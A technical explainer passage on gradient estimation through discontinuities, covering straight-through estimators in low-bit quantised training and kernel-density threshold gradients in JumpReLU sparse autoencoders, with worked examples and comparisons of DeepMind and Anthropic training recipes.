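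- Below 0.5, r is 0 and the gradient is −0.7, so the precise weight rises by 0.007 per step.
- At 0.5 or above, r is 1 and the gradient is 0.3, so the precise weight falls by 0.003 per step.

The precise weight therefore moves to 0.5 and hovers there. In every ten steps, it rounds to 1 seven times and to 0 three times. The average loss is 0.105, more than twice what it would be if the rounded weight stayed at 1. When the precise weight is above 0.5, the gradient has the wrong sign, as in the earlier one-unit example, because it measures the slope at r = 1 instead of the effect of switching to 0.

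Lowering the learning rate does not help. With a rate of 0.0001, the full-precision weight moves a hundredth as far at each step, but 30% of the time it still rounds to 0. Changing the backward rule may not help either, since most rules only multiply the gradient by a positive number.

In a real network, each flip also adds noise to the gradients of other weights. Yang and Aamodt (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, note that this noise gets worse with fewer bits because the allowed values are further apart. They trained language models with 2-bit weights and activations using three leading rounding methods, and with each method many precise weights piled up at the rounding boundaries.

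*TetraJet-v2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in language models trained with 4-bit weights, activations and gradients. In its number format, 0 and 0.5 are neighbouring values, so the rounded value of a weight near 0.25 (after scaling) can flip between them. As the learning rate approached zero at the end of training, the unrounded weights settled but the rounded weights kept changing drastically.

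### Keeping weights away from the boundaries

Earlier methods suppressed flipping by freezing the weights that flipped most often, or by adding a penalty that pulled each full-precision weight towards its rounded value. Both can also prevent useful changes if applied too strongly.

Chen and colleagues reset the weights instead. Their program adds up how far each rounded weight has moved over a period and divides this by how far the precise weight has moved. A high ratio means tiny updates are causing large jumps. The program then sets the precise weight to its current rounded value, which leaves the network's output unchanged. In the one-weight example, a reset to 1 would stop the flipping for about 170 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or 17,000 steps at 0.0001. This is one reason to reset weights late in training, when the learning rate is low. But about three times in ten, the weight would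 be reset to 0, which is the worse value.

They combined the reset with more accurate rounding and a method for handling extreme activations. Together, the three methods closed 51.3% of the average performance gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training, in models with up to 370 million parameters. That figure doesn't show how much the reset contributed. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) adapts the reset to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its components.

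Both projects also round the gradients. Rounding to the nearest value would introduce a separate bias by turning many small gradients into zero, so they round up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. If the allowed values are 0 and 0.5, a gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. This removes the bias from rounding the gradients, but the gradient still goes straight through the rounding of the weights, so the flipping remains.

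Yang and Aamodt's 2026 method spreads out all the weights in a layer after every update. It ranks them from lowest to highest and replaces each with the value that a bell curve centred on zero would have at that rank. The order of the weights stays the same, but they can no longer pile up at a boundary. The method has no settings to tune and adds about 4% to the training time. It lowered perplexity by 2.5 points on average and by up to 21 points, in language models with up to 610 million parameters and as little as 1 bit per weight and activation. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely options.)

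### Checking the gradient against the loss

The remedies above leave the straight-through gradient as it is. In their 2025 work, Yang and Aamodt tried to correct it with a method called FOGZO, which measures how the loss actually changes when the weights move:

1. Compute the straight-through gradient and rescale it to length 1.
2. Add a small random vector to get a direction u.
3. Move all the precise weights a short distance ε along u and measure the loss, then do the same in the opposite direction.
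4. Subtract the second loss from the first, divide by 2ε, and multiply u by the result to get the new gradient.

Methods that use measured losses in this way are called zeroth-order methods. If the straight-through gradient points the wrong way, the measured difference is negative and reverses it. If moving in that direction doesn't affect the loss, the gradient shrinks to zero.

Yang and Aamodt illustrate the error with the loss r³ − r/4, where r is the weight rounded to a whole number. The loss is 0 at r = 0 and 0.75 at r = 1, and it rises with every whole-number step in r, so the weight should always go down. But the derivative at r = 0 is −0.25, so the straight-through rule pushes a weight of 0.3 up. Their correction compares the losses at two points, a distance ε above and below the weight, and they recommend ε = 0.29 for whole-number rounding. For a weight of 0.3, the points are 0.59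 and 0.01, which round to 1 and 0. The difference in loss gives a gradient of 0.75/0.58 = 1.3, which has the right sign. For a weight of 0.1, both points round to 0, so the gradient is 0 and the weight stays where it is, although it should still go down.

The correction takes two extra forward passes per step. With 2-bit weights, the image model DeiT-Tiny gained much more from it with a fixed spacing between the allowed values than with a spacing that each layer learned, but the language model's perplexity fell by a similar amount in both cases:

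| Model | Spacing | Measure | Straight-through | FOGZO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny (images) | Fixed | Accuracy | 62.7% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-18 (images) | Fixed | Accuracy | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LLaMA, 9 million parameters | Fixed | Perplexity | 110.0 | 105.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny (images) | Learned | Accuracy | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-18 (images) | Learned | Accuracy | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| LLaMA, 9 million parameters | Learned | Perplexity | 104.3 | 99.7 |

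When the spacing was learned, most of the differences were within the variation between runs. For DeiT-Tiny, learning the spacing improved accuracy more than correcting the gradient did. In the largest model, which had 300 million parameters and 2-bit weights and activations, perplexity fell only from 22.90 to 22.72.

The extra passes take time, so Yang and Aamodt also compared runs that took the same time. A smaller language model trained with plain straight-through for the first 70% of its steps and FOGZO for the rest reached a perplexity of 37.9. Plain straight-through reached 38.3 in the same 3.7 hours, although it trained on 17% more text.

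### Codebook lookup

Straight-through estimators can also train networks that use vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. An encoder outputs a vector, the program looks up the nearest entry, and a decoder works from that entry. The backward pass copies the gradient at the chosen entry to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not changed the vector. The copied gradient doesn't depend on how close the encoder's output was to the chosen entry or to the next nearest one.

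This gradient bypasses the codebook, so the entries need their own updates, which usually pull each entry towards the encoder outputs assigned to it. An entry that is never the nearest to an output gets no update. With entries at 0, 1 and 5 and encoder outputs between 0 and 1.5, the entry at 5 would never move. Much of a codebook can go unused this way, which is called codebook collapse. A more accurate gradient for the encoder would not necessarily fix it, because the unused entries would still get no updates. A common remedy is to replace unused entries with recent encoder outputs.

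### From small proofs to large models

The proofs explain some of what happens in large models. The flipping in the one-weight example also appears in language models with hundreds of millions of parameters and, as the example predicts, persists at low learning rates. The need for centred inputs fits the observation that low-precision networks train better with normalisation layers.

The guarantees of descent are harder to transfer because they were proved for one layer of thresholds, independent and normally distributed inputs, and labels from a network of the same form. In deeper networks, each layer adds its own errors to the gradient, and the failure of the ReLU rule in ResNet-20 shows that a guarantee for two layers may not hold for twenty. The theorems also leave the constants in their sample counts unspecified. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, n² is about 17 million and n⁴ is about 280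 trillion, but without the constants we can't use these counts to tell whether a particular dataset is large enough.

FOGZO offers some indirect evidence about larger models, because it worked best when it stayed very close to the straight-through direction. In the runs with 2-bit weights and activations on a model with 100 million weights, the random part was about a tenth as long as the straight-through part. The small improvements could mean either that the straight-through direction was already good or that one random direction per step is too little to correct an error spread over so many weights.

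Telling these apart would require a much better estimate of the true gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Yang and Aamodt made such estimates only for a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits, using up to 7,960 random directions per step, about as many as the network had parameters. With enough directions, this purely zeroth-order method, which trains on measured losses alone, reached a lower loss than straight-through, so the bias did hurt training in that network. FOGZO could match the zeroth-order method's loss with 796 times less computation.

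## How does a kernel density estimate train a threshold, and where does it err?

A kernel estimator calculates a threshold's gradient from the examples that fall in a narrow window around it. As the window narrows and the amount of data grows, the estimate approaches the true slope of the expected loss, unlike the straight-through estimate, which generally doesn't. With a window of practical width, the kernel estimate is slightly biased and very noisy, but the noise largely averages out over many training steps. In a sparse autoencoder, changing the weights of the encoder, which computes the pre-activations, also moves examples across the threshold. The original method makes a separate error by leaving this effect out of the weights' gradient.

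### The slope at a threshold

A latent in a JumpReLU autoencoder has a pre-activation z, a threshold θ and a direction d of length 1. The loss on an example is the squared distance between the input x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty λ for each active latent.

As in the flagging example, slightly raising the threshold from θ to θ + δ switches the latent off for examples with pre-activations between those two values and affects no others.

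Raising the threshold θ by a small amount δ switches the latent off for examples whose pre-activations lie between θ and θ + δ. These examples make up about p(θ)δ of the data, where p is the probability density of the pre-activations. If p(θ) = 0.2, raising θ by 0.01 switches the latent off for about 0.2% of examples. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) expresses this as a derivative, with the probability that the latent is active changing with θ at a rate of −p(θ).

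Each switch saves λ but also changes the reconstruction. Let r be the part of the input that the other latents and the decoder's bias parameter leave unexplained. The squared error is |r − θd|² if the latent is on and |r|² if it is off, so switching it off raises the error by

I = |r|² − |r − θd|² = 2θ(d · r) − θ².

Multiplying the number of switches by the average effect of each gives the slope of the expected loss in θ, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive as

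(E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ).

E[I | z = θ] is the average of I over the examples exactly at the threshold. Suppose d · r averages 0.8 over these examples, with θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. Then the average I is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, and each switch raises the loss by 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. With a density of 0.2, the slope is +0.06, so gradient descent lowers the threshold and the latent becomes active more often.

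The density affects the size of the slope but not its sign. The threshold settles where the average I equals λ, so for examples right at the threshold, the average benefit of switching the latent on equals the penalty. If the latent's output at the threshold is correct on average, then d · r = θ, I = θ², and the best threshold is √λ.

### From the formula to a window

A finite batch will almost never contain an example with a pre-activation of exactly θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the examples within a distance ε/2 of it:

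1. Find the examples in the batch whose pre-activations lie between θ − ε/2 and θ + ε/2.
2. For each of them, compute 2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ, where 2θ d · (x − x̂) stands in for I.
3. Add up the results and divide by Nε, where N is the batch size.

The kernel estimate includes estimates of both factors of the slope. The number of examples in the window, divided by Nε, estimates the density, and the average result per example in the window estimates E[I | z = θ] − λ. For instance, if 41 of 4,096 examples fall in a window of width 0.01, the estimated density is 41/(4,096 × 0.01), or about 1.

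An ordinary backward pass carries out these steps if the programmer supplies two substitute derivatives with respect to θ. Inside the window, the derivative of the latent's output is −θ/ε, and the derivative of the on/off count in the penalty is −1/ε. Outside the window, both are zero. The first derivative has the factor −θ because the output drops by θ when the latent switches off at the threshold.

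The window has the same shape as the box surrogates for spiking networks, but here its width determines its height. The box must have an area of 1 for the count inside it to estimate a density, so a window half as wide has to be twice as high.

### Bias and variance of kernel estimates

Counting nearby examples to estimate a density is called kernel density estimation. The kernel is the weighting function, and the box is the simplest one. Zambom and Dias (2012), in *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics*, give its standard errors, which for a box of width ε are approximately:

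- a bias of ε²p″(θ)/24, where p″ is the second derivative of the density
- a variance of p(θ)/(Nε).

Halving the width ε cuts the bias to a quarter but doubles the variance. The bias depends on ε² because a steady slope in the density adds no bias. If the density is rising, the window takes in too many examples on one side and too few on the other, and the two errors cancel, so the remaining bias comes from the curvature. The width that minimises the total error shrinks slowly, in proportion to N to the power −1/5.

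People had used kernel estimates on discontinuous functions long before sparse autoencoders. Liu and Hong (2011), in *Kernel Estimation of the Greeks for Options with Discontinuous Payoffs*, used them to estimate how the value of a financial option responds to market conditions. Suppose an option of the kind Glasserman and Karmarkar studied pays 1 if the asset ends above 100, and the asset starts at 100. Raising the starting price by 1 raises a final price of 100 by 1. If the density of final prices at 100 is 0.02, this moves 2% of the simulated paths above 100, so the slope of the option's value is 0.02.

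Their general formula covers payoffs that also vary smoothly above the line. The slope then combines the average of the ordinary derivatives with a boundary term for the paths that cross the line. They estimate the boundary term with a kernel. At the best kernel width, the error falls as n to the power −2/5, where n is the number of simulations, so halving the error takes 5.7 times as many simulations, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

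A related method in economics shows why the width matters even with unlimited data. Charles Manski's maximum score estimator fits a model of yes/no choices by maximizing the number it predicts correctly, so its objective is a sum of step functions. Joel Horowitz replaced the steps with smooth ramps. As he explains in an interview with Lee (2024), *The ET Interview*, ramps of a fixed width don't give the correct parameters however large the sample is, so the ramps must steepen as the sample grows. With a standard choice of ramp, the error falls at the same −2/5 rate, according to *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020). The original method's error falls more slowly, at a rate of −1/3.

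Rajamanoharan and colleagues keep ε fixed at 0.001 throughout training, so training for longer reduces the noise in their thresholds but not the bias.

### The bias in a one-latent autoencoder

For a JumpReLU latent, the bias is larger than the standard formula gives, because the quantity the program averages jumps at the threshold. We can calculate this bias using the smallest possible autoencoder.

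Suppose the input is a single number z, spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its density is 1. An active latent reproduces z exactly but incurs a penalty of λ = 0.25. An inactive latent outputs 0, which leaves an error of z². The latent should be active when z² is more than 0.25, so the best threshold is 0.5. At a threshold of θ, the true slope of the expected loss is θ² − 0.25.

In the window, the program computes 2θ(x − x̂) − λ for each example. Below the threshold, x − x̂ is z, because the latent is off. Above the threshold it is 0. The average over the window is therefore

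θ² − λ − θε/4,

which is too low by θε/4. With ε = 0.4, it is zero at θ = 0.552 instead of 0.5. The latent is then active on 45% of examples when it should be active on 50%. The expected loss rises by less than 1%, from 0.1667 to 0.1681, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum.

The last term is proportional to ε, not ε². At θ = 0.5, the value of 2θ(x − x̂) is 0.5 just below the threshold and 0 just above it. Their average, 0.25, is the correct value of I. (Rajamanoharan and colleagues get the same result by defining the step function as ½ exactly at the threshold.) But in a window of width 0.4, the value falls to 0.3 at the lower edge and stays at 0 everywhere above the threshold, so no excess above the threshold offsets the shortfall below it. *Nonparametric Estimation and Testing on Discontinuity of Positive Supported Densities* (2016) describes the same problem in estimating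 a density next to a jump, where the data on each side have to be used separately and the first-order bias never cancels.

In this example the threshold ends up too high, but the direction of the error depends on the density. If the density varies, the error in the slope becomes −(θε/4) · [p(θ) + θp′(θ)], where p′ is the derivative of the density. Where the density falls steeply, as it might in the upper tail of a rarely active latent, the bracketed term is negative and the threshold ends up too low.

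The bias in the example, as a fraction of θ², is ε/(4θ), so it matters most for small thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001, which is equal to ε, so the bias is initially 25% of θ². It falls to 0.5% of θ² by the time a threshold has grown to 0.05.

If the program used the exact formula for I, the first-order error would disappear, leaving only the usual error from curvature. Since d has length 1, d · r equals d · (x − x̂) plus the latent's current output, and the program already has both numbers. In the example, the exact formula gives I = 2θz − θ² on both sides of the threshold, which averages to exactly θ² over the window.

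### Noise from a nearly empty window

In a batch of 4,096 examples, about 4.1 × p(θ) fall in a window of width 0.001. For the one-latent autoencoder, where p(θ) = 1, the table shows the bias and standard deviation of the slope estimate from one batch at θ = 0.5.

| Width ε | Examples in the window | Bias | Standard deviation | Threshold settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1,638 | −0.05 | 0.005 | 0.552 |
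| 0.1 | 410 | −0.0125 | 0.012 | 0.513 |
| 0.01 | 41 | −0.00125 | 0.039 | 0.501 |
| 0.001 | 4 | −0.000125 | 0.12 | 0.5001 |

At ε = 0.001, the estimate's standard deviation is about a thousand times its bias. Suppose the threshold is at 0.6, where the true slope is +0.11 and training should lower the threshold. Each example just below the threshold adds 0.47 to the sum and each one just above subtracts 0.25, so the estimate depends mostly on how many of the four or so nearby examples fall on each side. Its standard deviation is 0.19, so about three batches in ten raise the threshold instead.

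For a single batch, a width of about 0.08 would give the smallest total error. But training uses many batches, and averaging over 100 of them reduces the standard deviation at θ = 0.6 from 0.19 to 0.019, well below the slope of 0.11, without changing the bias. A much narrower window than the textbook rule recommends can therefore be the right choice for training.

The real density may be far from 1. Density is measured per unit of pre-activation, so it can be large when the pre-activations are small. If they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the density would be 20 at the centre and 0.22 at three standard deviations above it. A latent with its threshold at the centre would have about 80 examples in the window per batch, while one with its threshold at the higher point would average fewer than one. For 4,096 such values, the formula in Zambom and Dias gives a best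 overall width of about 0.014, which is 14 times the width that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use.

The method's lead developer has said that with these settings very few examples contribute to the estimate, even for the latents that are active most often. He expected the noise to average out because each step moves a threshold only slightly. The program trains the logarithm of θ with a learning rate of 0.00007, so a typical step with the Adam optimiser changes θ by about 0.007%. Larger batches and momentum, which averages the gradients of successive steps, should both reduce the noise. Neither helped much when the total amount of training data stayed the same, which suggests that noise was not limiting the results.

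The shape of the window made little difference either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared box, triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabola-shaped) kernels in autoencoders trained on 2 billion tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model. All four gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents. When a window contains a handful of examples, weighting them slightly differently cannot add much information, although Liu and Hong had recommended smooth kernels as more robust. A different symmetric kernel also doesn't remove the first-order bias, since it still averages over both sides of the jump.

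The kernel's width probably matters more than its shape, and every latent has to use the same width. The lead developer suspected that 0.001 is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. He thought that giving each latent its own width would improve training, but would require a reliable way to adjust the widths during training.

The best width also depends on the scale of the inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled the model's activations to have a mean squared length of 1, and found that ε = 0.001 then worked well across models and layers. O'Neill and colleagues used the same width with batches of 2,048, so each window held half as many examples. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with a different scale, uses a width of 1.0 and an initial threshold of 1.0.

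*Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (Fries, 2018) estimates the two factors of the slope separately, which reduces the noise without widening the window for both. A narrow window gives the average effect of crossing the threshold, and a wider window, or a line fitted to the counts, gives the density. The density is the noisier factor if the effect of crossing varies smoothly. For an option with a fixed payoff and 200,000 simulated paths, Fries reports that separating the two reduced the variance almost as far as possible.

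In the one-latent autoencoder, this would not help much on its own. The program computes an effect of 0.47 on one side of the threshold and −0.25 on the other, so the average over four examples is still noisy. The exact formula for I would give 0.11 on both sides, which would reduce the standard deviation of the original one-window estimate from 0.19 to 0.054. Fries's method could then remove most of what was left. The gain would be smaller in a real autoencoder, because the other latents make I vary from one example to the next.

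### The missing gradient for the encoder

The encoder computes the pre-activation as z = w · x + b, where w is the latent's weight vector and b is its bias parameter. Changing either of them moves examples across the threshold, just as changing θ does. The true slope of the expected loss in w or b therefore has the same two parts as in Liu and Hong's formula. The first is the ordinary gradient, which comes from the examples where the latent is active. The second is the boundary term

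−p(θ) · E[(I − λ) · z′ | z = θ],

where z′ is the derivative of the pre-activation with respect to the parameter. The minus sign is there because raising z switches the latent on, whereas raising θ switches it off.

The pseudocode published by Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes the first part and sets the second to zero, so the penalty λ has no direct influence on the encoder.

Leaving out a boundary term can move the point where training stops. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) proves that when the function being averaged has jumps, the full gradient is the ordinary gradient plus boundary terms, and gives a case where the ordinary gradient alone is wrong. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) simplifies that case to a reward of 1 whenever s + θ is at least 0, minus a penalty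 of θ²/2, where s is normally distributed noise. The ordinary gradient includes only the penalty's derivative, so training stops at θ = 0. The true optimum is about 0.37, because raising θ also makes the reward more likely.

For the encoder's bias parameter, the omission does no harm once the threshold has settled. Raising b by a small amount switches the same examples as lowering θ by that amount. Here z′ is 1, so the missing term is exactly minus the slope in θ. When the threshold reaches the point where its own slope is zero, the missing term is zero too. (The kernel estimate settles slightly away from that point, so in practice a small remainder is left.)

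For the weights, z′ is the input x, which differs between examples. Once the threshold has settled, the average of I − λ at the threshold is zero, but the average of (I − λ)x may not be. The remaining gradient for the weights is −p(θ) times the covariance between I and x among the examples at the threshold.

Suppose these examples come in two equally common kinds, with I = 0.45 for the first and I = 0.05 for the second. With λ = 0.25, the average I equals λ, so moving the threshold slightly does not change the average loss. But the latent should be on for the first kind and off for the second. Suppose also that one coordinate of the input is 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second. Raising the encoder's weight on that coordinate by δ pushes the first kind up by δ and the second kind down by δ. Every example that crosses the threshold, in either direction, then lowers the loss by 0.20.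 In total the loss falls by 0.2 · p(θ)δ, and the original method's gradient omits this effect entirely.

The missing term can only change the direction of the weight vector w, not its length, because all the examples at the threshold have the same value of w · x, which makes the covariance along w zero. The omission therefore affects which inputs the latent responds to, and adjusting the threshold cannot compensate for it. The ordinary gradient may partly compensate, since it also turns the weights to improve the reconstruction, but it excludes examples where the latent is just below its threshold.

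Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this need not be a problem, because the threshold can control sparsity while the other parameters improve reconstruction. They point out that the same division exists in TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest pre-activations on each input and have no sparsity penalty. The lead developer also reported that adding substitute derivatives for the other parameters worked less well than training only the thresholds this way. Noise might be the reason, because the same few examples in the window would have to supply a gradient for every weight of the latent, and a latent can have thousands of weights. The result is evidence only against this particular estimate of the missing term.

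### Thresholds close to zero

When a threshold falls below ε/2, part of its window covers negative pre-activations. To keep these from affecting the gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set every negative pre-activation to zero before applying the threshold. This doesn't change the latent's output, which is zero for those examples anyway.

In the published pseudocode, the safeguard does not have the intended effect on the threshold's gradient. If θ = 0.0004 and ε = 0.001, the window runs from −0.0001 to 0.0009. A pre-activation of −0.3 is well outside the window, but the safeguard changes it to 0, which is inside and is counted. The same happens to every negative pre-activation, and for a sparse latent these could be a large share of the data. The penalty's gradient on these examples pushes the threshold up, probably until it passes ε/2 and the zeros drop out of the window. Excluding examples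 with negative pre-activations from the count would avoid this.

The pseudocode also departs from the derivation by applying the penalty's step function to the latent's output instead of its pre-activation. The output is already zero below the threshold, so once θ is above ε/2, only the upper half of the window counts towards the penalty. If the density is about the same in both halves, this has the same effect as halving λ. In the one-latent autoencoder, the threshold would settle near 0.35 instead of 0.5. Researchers usually try many values of λ to get the sparsity they want, so they would compensate for this without noticing. According to a comment in the pseudocode, the penalty needs the pre-activations, so the code that trained the actual autoencoders may not have had this error.

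### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Despite the noise and the missing term, JumpReLU autoencoders did at least as well as the leading alternatives in 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on activations from three places in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They trained each one on 8 billion tokens and measured accuracy by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose.

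Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated autoencoders. The Gated design, introduced earlier in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also separates whether a latent is on from how large its output is. At the same average number of active latents, JumpReLU was consistently more accurate than Gated, and as accurate as TopK or slightly better. It also takes less computation per step than either, because TopK has to find the largest pre-activations and Gated needs an extra term in its loss. They call the result a "mild improvement".

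The comparison with Gated is more informative about the training method, because a Gated autoencoder that shares its weights between the two decisions computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU autoencoder. The difference in accuracy must then come from how the two learn. The Gated loss penalises the size of the pre-activations (an L1 penalty) because that has an ordinary gradient. JumpReLU penalises the number of active latents directly, which requires a substitute gradient. With an L1 penalty instead, JumpReLU's trade-off got worse, and according to the lead developer it was certainly not much better than Gated's. So at least part of the benefit seems to come from penalising the number of active latents directly, even with a noisy gradient.

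The same estimator works with other penalties on the count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained autoencoders with a penalty on the squared relative difference between L0 and a chosen target. These autoencoders ended close to their targets and had a similar trade-off.

Interpretability was about the same for all three designs. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders on whether each latent responded to a single concept, and the distributions of ratings were similar across designs. In an automated test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated, though scores varied much more within each design than between designs.

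JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents, which the paper defines as those active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. The original Gated method left about 40% of latents dead at the middle of the three layers, even though its training procedure periodically restarts them. But JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of all latents, fewer than 80 per autoencoder.

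## What goes wrong when sparse autoencoders learn their thresholds?

The most damaging error seems to be activating the wrong number of latents, which comes more from the training objective than from the threshold's gradient. Autoencoders that activate too few latents blend separate concepts, whether or not they learn their thresholds. Learned thresholds can also make training respond slowly, collapse, or miss its L0 target. The two best-known recipes, from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, use windows of very different widths, but they differ in so many other settings that the effect of the width is hard to isolate.

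### The two recipes

Gemma Scope 2 is DeepMind's open collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 language models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept the original kernel estimator and its width of 0.001 in every training run, but changed the penalty. Instead of a fixed cost for each active latent, the loss includes

λ · (2/L*) · (L0 − L*)²,

where L* is the target and L0 is the number of latents active on that input. One more active latent then costs about 4λ(L0/L* − 1). With a target of 100, this is λ at L0 = 125 and −λ at L0 = 75, so the penalty favours switching latents on when there are too few. Since the formula applies to each input separately, it also penalises variation. An autoencoder that activates 50 latents on half its inputs and 150 on the other half has the right average but still pays a penalty on every input.

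A second penalty discourages latents from being active too often. A latent's frequency is the average of its on/off output over a batch, so the same kernel estimate provides the gradient. The original JumpReLU autoencoders had a small group of latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. With an aggressive version of the penalty, no latents were active that often, so changing the objective solved this problem without a new estimator.

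In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) offer Anthropic's recipe as a starting point for other groups. It gives each latent a penalty of λ · tanh(4a), where a is the latent's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off near 1, so the recipe penalizes a strongly active latent by about λ and a weakly active one by less (0.38λ at a = 0.1). It also applies a small loss to inactive latents, which Conerly and colleagues found extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

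| Setting | DeepMind | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input scale (n values per vector) | Mean squared length 1 | Mean length √n |
| Window width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Initial threshold | 0.001 | About 1.1 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | About 0.0002 |
| Decoder vectors | Length 1 | Any length |
| Sparsity penalty reaches full strength | After 50,000 steps | At the end of training |

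### The widths on one scale

For a model with n = 2,304, such as Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's inputs are about √2,304 = 48 times as long as DeepMind's. A width of 2 on Anthropic's scale is 2/48 = 0.042 on DeepMind's, or 42 times DeepMind's width. The ratio is 2,000/√n, so it falls to 22 for n = 8,192.

The artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench* have 768 dimensions and a mean length of 28, almost exactly √768. On the same scale, the benchmark's width of 1.0 is therefore half of Anthropic's and 36 times DeepMind's.

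The effective width of Anthropic's window also varies between latents, because it depends on the length of each latent's decoder vector. Doubling a latent's decoder vector while halving its pre-activation and threshold leaves its output unchanged, but a window of width 2 is then twice as wide relative to the threshold. At the start of training the decoder vectors are about 0.58 long, so for n = 2,304 the window is 24 times as wide as DeepMind's. The original method's lead developer had wanted each latent to have its own width, but Anthropic's recipe does this only as a side effect.

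Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder vectors have length 1, its pre-activations follow a normal distribution, and its threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. An average of 0.9 examples per batch fall in the window with DeepMind's settings, compared with about 745 with Anthropic's. Anthropic's number is higher because its batch is 8 times as large and its window is 42 times as wide, and the wider window also reaches into a denser part of the distribution.

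This last effect is a bias. The estimated density is 2.6 times too high, which changes only the size of the step. But 94% of the examples in the window are below the threshold, and the estimated benefit of switching the latent on now comes mostly from examples well below it.

### What does the encoder receive?

The original method omits the effect of examples crossing the threshold from the encoder's gradient. Conerly and colleagues write that they let the gradient flow through the estimator to all parameters, but their formula for the encoder's side gives only the ordinary derivative, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. A kernel estimate of the missing effect would add θ/ε inside the window, or about 0.55 at the initial threshold. Anthropic published no code with the recipe, so it is unclear whether the formula is incomplete or they meant something weaker by "all parameters".

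The difference affects sparsity. The tanh penalty depends on the size of the activation, so it gives the encoder an ordinary gradient. But at an activation of 1.1, with a decoder vector of length 1, the penalty's slope is only about 0.002λ. Without the window term, the encoder would get almost no pressure to make such a latent less active.

The loss for inactive latents is also ambiguous. As printed, it compares the threshold with the latent's output, which is 0 for every inactive latent, so it would lower thresholds but give the encoder no gradient. Anthropic calls it the "pre-act loss", which suggests that the program uses the pre-activation instead, in which case the loss would also raise the pre-activations of inactive latents.

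The printed formulas also overstate the penalty's effect on the threshold. Raising θ past an example reduces the penalty by about λ. Below the threshold, the output is 0, where the slope of λ · tanh(4a) is 4λ, and the estimator extrapolates this slope over the whole jump of size θ, giving 4θλ. Above the threshold, the slope is nearly 0. If the examples are spread evenly across the window, the average estimate is 2θλ, which is 2.2λ at a threshold of 1.1 and 6λ at a threshold of 3. ReinMax makes the same error when a loss isn't quadratic. Adjusting λ to reach a desired L0 would compensate for the average overstatement, but not for the differences between latents.

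### Why the recipes behave differently

In 2025, a researcher who had tried both recipes reported that DeepMind's needed about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and changing the penalty seemed to have no effect. DeepMind's recipe never worked on small artificial datasets. Anthropic's recipe responded to the penalty with fewer tokens and also worked on artificial data.

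The thresholds' low starting value could cause much of the delay. In DeepMind's recipe, only the thresholds receive the sparsity penalty's gradient, and they start at 0.001. To reach three standard deviations in the example above, a threshold has to grow about 60-fold. It grows by at most about 0.007% per step on average, so this takes at least 59,000 steps, or 240 million tokens. If the noise in one batch is three times the average gradient, it takes about 770 million tokens.

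With Anthropic's settings, the same threshold would only have to grow from 1.1 to 3. This takes at least 5,000 steps (160 million tokens), and the gradient is much less noisy. Anthropic also starts with very short encoder vectors. If there are 32 times as many latents as input values, nearly every example initially falls inside every latent's window, so every threshold gets a gradient.

The two companies' choices about the encoder may also be compatible, because the extra derivatives that worked less well for DeepMind could help when the window holds hundreds of examples instead of a few.

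Testing this would require training the same autoencoder, with the same penalty and starting values, at several widths between 0.001 and 0.04. None of the experiments described here does that. McDougall and colleagues used only one width, and Conerly and colleagues say they have not extensively tested their choices one by one.

### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder with too few active latents can reconstruct its inputs better by learning the wrong directions. Suppose the data contain two orthogonal features, A and B, each of size 1, and A is present in 80% of the inputs that contain B. On these inputs, the limit on active latents allows B's latent to be active but not A's. If B's latent points exactly along B, the average squared error is 0.8. If it also includes 0.8 times A, the error falls to 0.16, but the latent no longer represents B alone.

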